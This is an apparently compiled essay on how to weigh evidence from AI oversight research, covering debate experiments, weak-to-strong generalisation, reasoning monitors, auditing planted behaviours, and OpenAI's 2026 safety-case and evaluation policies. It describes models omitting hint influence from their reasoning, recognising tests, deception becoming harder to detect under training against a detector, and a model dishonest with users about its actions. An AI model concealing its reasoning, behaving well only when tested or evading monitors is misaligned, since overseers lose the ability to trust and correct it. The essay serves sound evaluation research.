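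With human debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average, so the amount quoted doesn't explain the advantage. Which passages the judge saw may matter more. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. Showing judges both debaters' quotes without the arguments, as Parrish and colleagues did for single-turn debates, would help to show how much the arguments contribute.

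Accuracy also leaves out how sure the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who says 50% at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. They would have scored higher there by declaring both answers equally likely and going home, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time. Confident mistakes are costly under this rule. A judge who always claims to be 95% sure and is right 80% of the time averages −0.92 before any penalty for extra rounds. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time, which matters to anyone who plans to act on confident verdicts.

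In Khan and colleagues' study, the size of debate's advantage depends on what it is compared with. With human judges, debate beat the judge alone by 28 points but consultancy by only 10. With model judges, debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between the judge alone and the judge with the full text, while consultancy closed about 13%. The model judge alone scored 48%, close to chance, which suggests it hadn't learned the answers from its training data.

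Kenton and colleagues then ran the comparisons on nine tasks with four judge models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the judge alone, except for the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

The results were much less favourable when debaters and judge had the same information. On text-only questions of this kind, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. The one significant gain would not remain significant after a correction for four judges, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0125. Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be a clear advantage over the judge alone, or even performance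 equal to that of the judge with the article, and that they saw neither.

They give two reasons to remain hopeful. Developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so training them to judge might make them better at it. The experimenters also prompted the debaters to argue instead of training them to win. Both are reasonable explanations for a weak result, but neither is evidence that debate will do better after such training.

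Together, these experiments give good evidence that an honest opponent helps a judge who lacks information, but little evidence that it helps a judge who lacks ability, which is the gap people worry about most.

### When the adviser is usually right

Assigning answers also makes the test less realistic, because real systems choose which answer to defend, and today's models usually choose the right one. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model chose correctly on 88% of questions about articles, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

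They therefore tested open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it prefers, and open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and the other has to argue against it. On questions about articles, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But judges usually accepted the adviser's answer when it was wrong, and they noticed such mistakes much more often in open debate.

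A hypothetical example with two judges shows how this happens. A trusting judge agrees with the adviser 95% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. A careful judge answers correctly 85% of the time when the adviser is right and 60% of the time when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is right on 88% of questions, the trusting judge scores 84% and the careful judge 82%. If the adviser is right on only half, the trusting judge scores 50% and the careful judge 72.5%. The trusting judge scores higher whenever the adviser is right more than about 85% of the time, so a test with a mostly honest model can favour a judge who provides almost no oversight.

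Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, take this to its limit with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Judged by accuracy, it would beat any real method that pairs a weak judge with a strong and mostly truthful model. They propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

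agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because both probabilities are 1.

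A small demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters. The scoring used a measure based on squared errors in place of the logarithms.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

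Debate's score is about four times consultancy's but only slightly higher than that of the judge alone. If p is the average probability that the judge gives to the right answer, the squared-error score is 4p − 2 for the judge alone and for debates in which both sides speak at once. The scores therefore correspond to an average probability of about 81% for the judge alone and 85% or 86% after such a debate.

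Consultancy did far worse than no advice, while reading one argument without asking questions did about as well as no advice. A method could therefore beat consultancy here and still be worse than no advice. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation itself made this judge easier to manipulate. They also note that an average can hide rare but serious failures, and suggest also looking at a method's worst scores.

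The agent score difference is an improvement because it doesn't depend on how often a model is honest, but it does depend on how well the model argues for a false answer when told to. Current models may be poor at this. In a study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, acting as a consultant, defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, the judges were right 60% of the time.

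### Stronger debaters

A single accuracy figure is weak evidence of how a method will work with future models, so researchers also test whether results improve as debaters get better. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. When skilled people argued in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy.

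This trend is better evidence for debate than any of the individual scores, because a method that worked only because the liars were weak should get worse as they improve. But Kenton and colleagues found only a small effect, clearest on questions about articles. On other questions, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness. The researchers also found no substantial benefit from selecting the most persuasive of four arguments.

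Researchers can also measure how the probability of successful oversight changes as the model becomes more capable relative to its overseer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship. Tests on later models can refute predictions based on such a curve. But the curve can't rule out that a much stronger debater would find a way to mislead judges that no current debater, human or AI, has thought of.

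### How much a student recovers from a weak teacher

Weak supervision involves no arguments, only a larger model (the student) learning from the labels of a smaller one (the teacher). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure success by training the larger model a second time, on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

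If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copies all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the right answers scores 1. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

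The fraction does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 78%, 79% and 80% also give 0.5. With 1,000 test questions, the student's accuracy here has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the fraction is about −0.8 to 1.8, even if the other two scores are exact. For the first example, the interval is about 0.36 to 0.64. Readers therefore need all three scores, not only the fraction.

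Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last task is closest to how developers shape a model's behaviour, so its result should count most.

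Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels, raised the median on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was widest. The term made little difference or made results worse on some tasks.

The correct labels must not influence the student's training, because real overseers wouldn't have them. Burns and colleagues found that using the correct labels to choose when to stop training added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered on the language tasks. They call this cheating and don't count it. They checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later.

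A recent case shows why such precautions are necessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving methods for a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for another five days, a combined 800 hours, using a server that evaluated their attempts, and reached 0.97. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. Making so many attempts at one small problem can easily produce a method that works only on that problem, though a method can also fail at a larger scale for reasons other than overfitting.

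### Whether the student already knew the answers

A student may beat its teacher because it saw the test questions, or very similar ones, during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In that case, the weak labels would have taught it little.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them appeared in the student's pretraining data. The teacher gets 60% right on both those 300 and the other 700.

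| Questions | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seen in pretraining | 60% | 90% | 95% | 0.86 |
| 700 not seen | 60% | 62% | 75% | 0.13 |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 70.4% | 81% | 0.50 |

The student barely outperforms its teacher on questions where it has to work out the answer, even though the overall figure looks respectable. Comparing the student with the ceiling model doesn't remove the problem, because the ceiling model has seen the same questions.

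*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models were generally more likely to answer a question correctly if they had seen it before, but still got some of these questions wrong. To find out how much of a gain comes from memory, researchers can report results for seen and unseen questions separately, or test the model on questions written after its training data ends.

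The published results don't settle whether memory helped the students. Students did best on popular public benchmarks and worst on OpenAI's private data about people's preferences, as one would expect if it did. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and preferences may be harder to learn from a poor teacher. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same teacher. Larger models tend to remember more, so one might expect the opposite if memory of the puzzles were the main cause.

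Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of saved copies of Pythia and OLMo models from different points in pretraining. Early copies failed to beat their teachers, and later ones succeeded. Pretraining therefore seems essential for these models, but the result doesn't show what they gained from it. A model trained on more text has seen more test questions and has also developed better general concepts, and either could explain its success. Success correlated with how clearly a model's activations represent concepts as directions, which fits the explanation that better concepts helped but doesn't rule out exposure to test questions.

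Burns and colleagues raise a broader version of the objection, which would apply even if no test question had leaked. Their models learned from text in which people perform the tasks well, so training on weak labels may only have activated a skill the student already had. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with a few correctly answered examples in the prompt as they did after training on correct labels, so their knowledge was easy to bring out.

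For many purposes this is not a problem, because Burns and colleagues want a weak teacher to bring out what a strong model already knows, rather than teach it new skills. But human text contains no examples of skills beyond any person's, so a model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out. The experiments support the claim that weak labels can bring out abilities that people have demonstrated in writing, but they hardly test whether this works for abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

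*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) offers another explanation for the gains. It divides the patterns in the data into easy ones, which the teacher can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. Suppose some film reviews contain both the word "terrible" and subtle irony. The teacher labels them correctly because of the word, and the student learns from these labels to recognize irony. The student can then judge ironic reviews that contain no obvious words. If this explanation is right, removing the reviews with both patterns from the student's training data should shrink the gain. Removing them would hardly affect a student that relied on memory.

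Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which is encouraging, but small models may make mistakes that are unusually hard to imitate. A future model that has read a great deal of human writing might easily predict a human supervisor's mistakes. Researchers can test this by using teachers whose mistakes are systematic and easy to learn. Burns and colleagues have begun to do this, and their early results suggest that students generalise better when the mistakes are hard to imitate.

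### Inserting a hint to test a reasoning monitor

A reasoning monitor is useful only if a model's written reasoning contains signs of what affects the model's behaviour. Researchers usually can't check this, because they don't know what affected the behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by supplying the influence themselves.

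Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint was probably the cause, since nothing else in the prompt has changed. They then check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

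A few switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 300 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 40. Each remaining option got about 20 switches without a hint pointing to it, so about 20 of the 300 are probably accidental. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 70 cases, the raw acknowledgment rate is 70/300, or 23%, and the corrected rate is 70/280, or 25%.

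The test is severe for the claim that written reasoning reliably reveals what influenced an answer, and both models failed it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a monitor would notice a long and complicated plan, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. A task that requires the model to write down its steps will give a monitor more to read. The test also covers only omissions. To measure false alarms, researchers need cases where the hint was present but made no difference.

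OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) uses a wider range of tests. Some change the prompt, as the hint test does, and check whether a monitor can recognise the effect. Others test whether the monitor can tell how a model reached its answer, or detect a particular property of the result, such as a hidden flaw. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25.

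To measure what the reasoning adds, the researchers also ran monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors that read the reasoning generally did better, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. This is good evidence that the tested models' reasoning contained useful information. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a stronger monitor may find signs that a weaker one misses. The score gives equal weight to cases with and without misbehaviour, so it doesn't show what share of alarms would be correct when misbehaviour is rare.

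In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for its new model GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that worked on one model may therefore work less well on the next, so developers need to repeat the tests on each new model with the monitor they intend to use.

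## Combining results and carrying them to a new setting

Developers who retest a monitor on every new model soon have many results to combine. If the tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three successes with ratios of 3, 4 and 2 give a combined ratio of 24. Tests are independent in this sense if someone who already knew whether the method works couldn't use one result to predict the next.

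Tests of a method are often not independent, because they share a model family, a dataset or a flaw. Suppose a working method always passes a certain test, and the test's dataset has a 30% chance of containing a giveaway, such as different formatting, that lets even a useless method pass every time. Without a giveaway, a useless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck. It then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 overall, so one success gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. If ten tests use the same dataset, a useless method still has about a 30% chance of passing them all, so ten successes give a ratio of about 3.3, whereas multiplying the ten separate ratios would give more than 50,000. More tests on that dataset cannot raise the ratio above about 3.3, but two successes on separately built datasets, each with its own 30% chance of a giveaway, give a ratio of about 8.9.

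### Forty models that count as thirteen

Suppose testers make 40 models with planted behaviours, five from each of 8 recipes, where a recipe is a combination of training data and training method. A tool finds the behaviour in 32 of them, a success rate of 80%. Models from the same recipe tend to be easy or hard together, and we assume their results have a correlation of 0.5. The tool then has a 90% chance of success on a model if it succeeded on another from the same recipe, but only a 40% chance if it failed on the other.

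If n is the number of models, m the number from each recipe and ρ the correlation, the models are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 13

With 40 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 65% to 90%. With 13, it runs from about 53% to 93%. If people who only read transcripts find 60% of the behaviours, only the narrower interval would show that the tool does better.

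Making more models from the same recipes hardly helps. 100 models from each of eight recipes would count as about 16 independent models, while 40 models from 40 unrelated recipes would count as 40. Testers should at least report the results for each recipe separately, because they seldom know in advance how strongly results from the same recipe are correlated, and eight recipes give only a rough estimate.

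Repeated runs on the same model may be correlated, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. In the hardest group of AuditBench models, each success rate is based on 224 runs, 16 on each of 14 models. If runs on the same model had a correlation of 0.3, the 224 runs would provide about as much evidence as 41 independent runs. This matters less when comparing two tools on the same models, because a model that is hard for one tool is often hard for the other too.

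### Different kinds of test

Repeating one kind of test mainly helps to rule out luck, while adding a different kind can rule out a rival explanation that repetition can't. For example, if a tool beats null systems, its score doesn't come from the input alone. If it beats transcript readers, it provides information beyond what the model says. If it also succeeds on behaviours planted without documents, it isn't just detecting traces of documents.

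In *On Interpretability's Robustness* (2023), Dana argues that researchers will probably never be able to prove that an interpretability tool generalises, and should instead look for several independent kinds of evidence. His project set out to test whether a single direction could classify a concept, steer a model towards it and erase it. Other researchers who ran such tests found that removing a concept was harder than steering towards it, which they wouldn't have noticed if they had only repeated the steering test.

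Different kinds of evidence can still depend on each other. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors couldn't detect that reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use would be weak evidence that there were none. The four answers therefore shouldn't count as four independent successes.

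### Failures that nobody publishes

Unpublished failures can make a field's record misleading even if every published experiment is sound. Suppose researchers propose 100 methods, of which 10 work, and test each one once. A working method has an 80% chance of passing and a useless one has a 5% chance, so about 8 working methods and 4 or 5 useless ones will pass.

Now suppose three teams independently test each method and publish only successes. Nearly all of the 10 working methods will have at least one published success, but so will about 13 of the 90 useless ones. More than half of the methods with a published success are useless, so the extra testing has made the published record less reliable. If the teams published every result, readers could require at least two successes out of three. About 9 working methods would meet that standard, along with probably no more than one useless method.

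Developers control access to their most capable models, so they may influence which results are published. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently.

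### Repeating the training from a new start

Researchers can also repeat a study after changing something that shouldn't matter. For an SAE, the simplest change is the seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 directions, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, with different seeds. They counted a direction as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction within about 45 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

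On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Just over half of the directions were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing unstable directions did much less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The labels of unstable directions were also more often about fragments of words.

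A direction can be unstable without being noise. Two people can describe positions on the same map using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. The unstable directions seem to behave similarly, because together they cover much the same region of activation space in every SAE. In a simulation where 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a shared plane, those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable direction in a real model.

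If a direction reappears with nearly every seed, it is unlikely to be an accident of the SAE's starting weights. Its label may still be wrong, because all 96 SAEs used the same model, text and training method, and a flaw in any of these would affect them all. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those directions were stable, although their labels could still score well. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which a good label score might not have done.

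Changing the amount of training data gives a similar result. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with others trained on 500 million. The smaller training sets often gave nearly the same scores for reconstruction and for detecting a concept with a single direction, but the directions were often different. The table shows the share of directions that closely matched one in the SAE trained on the most data, for two SAE designs trained on Gemma-2-2B.

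| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A looser rule, which only requires the SAEs' encoders and decoders to pick the same partner for a direction, gives 67% for BatchTopK even at 5 million tokens. But such partners can have little in common. In one moderately similar pair, one SAE's label was about medicine, particularly cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues sensibly recommend checking whether a direction is reproducible before making claims about it, but accept that someone who only needs good reconstruction may not have to.

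A method's settings can matter as much as its training data. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the directions active on the original stayed active. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k directions with the highest scores for each activation. When they raised k from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rarely used direction stayed active fell from about 65% to 50%. Commonly used directions were much more stable. The rare ones tended to be near the cutoff, where a small change in wording could push them out. Some may represent the wording itself, in which case a paraphrase should turn them off. But an auditor who searches for a rare behaviour with such a direction could miss it because the model phrased it differently, and couldn't detect the problem from the better reconstruction score.

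### What zero misses in 60 trials leaves possible

A monitor that catches all 60 of 60 planted attacks has an observed miss rate of zero. As in tests for false alarms on innocent models, a perfect score only sets an upper limit on the true rate. The 95% upper limit for the miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

When a method succeeds in 60 tests out of 60, the interval for its miss rate still extends to about 4.9%, which would mean about 490 misses among 10,000 real attacks. After 10 successes out of 10, the interval extends to 26%. Reporting only "no misses" hides these possible misses and the difference between the two results.

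The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 60 attacks are five variations on each of 12 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 20 independent trials and the upper limit rises to about 14%. Even a correctly calculated interval accounts only for chance in which attacks the testers sampled, not for the possibility that real attacks are of a different kind.

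### Which differences matter in a new setting

Joshi and colleagues analyse this problem using the theory of causal transport, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to work out when an effect measured in one population can be expected in another. The researcher states the effect, lists how the old and new settings differ, and asks whether any of those differences could change the effect. An effect is transportable if what is known about both settings justifies applying it to the new one.

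In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common each kind of input is. Suppose steering makes a model refuse 90% of plainly worded harmful requests and 30% of those disguised as role-play. If 80% of the test requests are plain, the overall rate is 78%. If only 30% are plain in real use, we can calculate the new rate from the same measurements:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%

The method works as well on each kind of request as before, but the overall rate falls by 30 points. If real users also disguise requests in a way nobody has tested, there is no measurement for those requests to put into the calculation. The calculation also fails if the 90% and 30% rates change, as they might in a new model.

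Joshi and colleagues use this to explain several known failures. For example, researchers have edited a fact in a model, but the old answer returned when someone paraphrased the question. The researchers had in effect assumed that the edit would carry over to other wordings. How much must carry over may also depend on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right region of activation space, while editing knowledge needs the individual directions. If so, an SAE whose directions change with the seed while covering the same region might be reliable enough for steering but not for editing.

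The theory makes assumptions explicit, but it doesn't supply the facts needed to check them. Joshi and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether it can predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts the edit will work on. For now, the theory mainly helps testers decide which differences to investigate.

Results are hard to carry over to a rarer behaviour because ordinary testing may produce no cases of it. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Testers therefore have to rely on prompted or planted cases, which may differ from natural ones.

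Running more of the same trials won't solve the problem of a model recognising tests. Suppose a model behaves well in all 60 trials, but it recognised 48 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway. Only the other 12 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 95% upper limit for its rate of misbehaviour in that situation is about 22%, rather than the 5% you would get by counting all 60. If it had recognised all 60, the trials would provide no direct evidence about that rate.

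### When developers train against a detector

A detector's track record comes from cases where its signal and the behaviour occurred together. Training a model to avoid the signal can produce the behaviour without the signal. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector flags 95 of the deceptive models and 9 of the honest ones, and the developer discards them all. Only 5 of the remaining 896 models are deceptive, so the detector has been very useful. But it missed those five, so running it again and getting no alarms gives no further evidence that the remaining models are honest.

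Training can apply this kind of selection thousands of times, in small steps. If the reward depends on the detector's output, any change that stops the detector from flagging the model will raise the reward, whether the model becomes less deceptive or its deception becomes harder to detect. The detector's earlier success rate can't show which has happened, because the developer measured it on models that had not been trained against the detector.

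Developers can reduce the problem by keeping at least one method out of training and using it only for testing. This protection is incomplete, because if they keep changing the training until the reserved method no longer flags a problem, they are also selecting for models that evade that method, though more slowly.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand better evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. For an AI developer, let C be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and D the cost of delaying a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is safe, releasing it has the lower expected cost when

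p > C / (C + D)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability just above 50% is enough. If releasing an unsafe model would be 99 times as bad as the other mistake, the probability has to exceed 99%. A developer who starts with even odds would then need a likelihood ratio above 99. In the earlier example, where each dataset had a 30% chance of containing a giveaway, tests on one dataset could provide a ratio of at most 3.3. Three separately built datasets could provide at most 37, so the developer would need at least four.

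Under the same formula, people can act on much weaker evidence when a mistake does little harm. An unreliable tool may be good enough for choosing which transcripts to read first, since an error wastes only a few minutes. If a developer wants to remove another safeguard because the tool has found nothing, the tool needs a far better record.

Critics object that this mixes values into evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave decisions to others. The objection matters in practice here, since a company that wants to release a model could set a low threshold and then call its evidence strong. But values can't be kept out entirely, because testers who decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as deceptive are also deciding whether they would rather risk false alarms or misses.

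The best compromise is to report the likelihood ratio or interval separately from the threshold, and to publish the threshold before the test. People who disagree about how bad an unsafe release would be can then use the same evidence. Testers should also say how they handled ambiguous cases, so others can check whether a different choice would change the result.

### What OpenAI asks of its own evidence

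OpenAI's procedures show how the standard of evidence can vary with the decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that includes classifiers reading a model's activations. After an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes sense even if most alerts are false. If 9% are real, pausing is worthwhile whenever missing a real violation would do more than about ten times as much harm as a needless pause. OpenAI required more evidence to start a large training run. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered further evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

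One way to organise such evidence is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument is tied to a context, a list of good test scores doesn't meet this definition without an explanation of why the scores should hold where people will use the system.

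In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The guidelines don't cover deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of test recognition that block further progress. They also say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it. Monitors should catch a high share of misaligned actions, and developers should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

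These requirements are sensible, but each depends on a measurement that needs its own evidence. A limit on test-awareness offers little protection if the measure mostly detects benchmark format, as Devbunova's standard probe did. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitors, so that one can stop a problem that another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, both will miss 0.25% of attacks.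 If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many. Testers therefore need to attack the layers together as well as one at a time.

OpenAI has also acted on bad results. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. A bad result like this can be easier to act on than a good one, because test-awareness could explain why a model behaves better in a test than in real use but is less likely to explain worse behaviour.

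OpenAI wants some of these demands to apply to everyone. In September it called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later proposal that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. At the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
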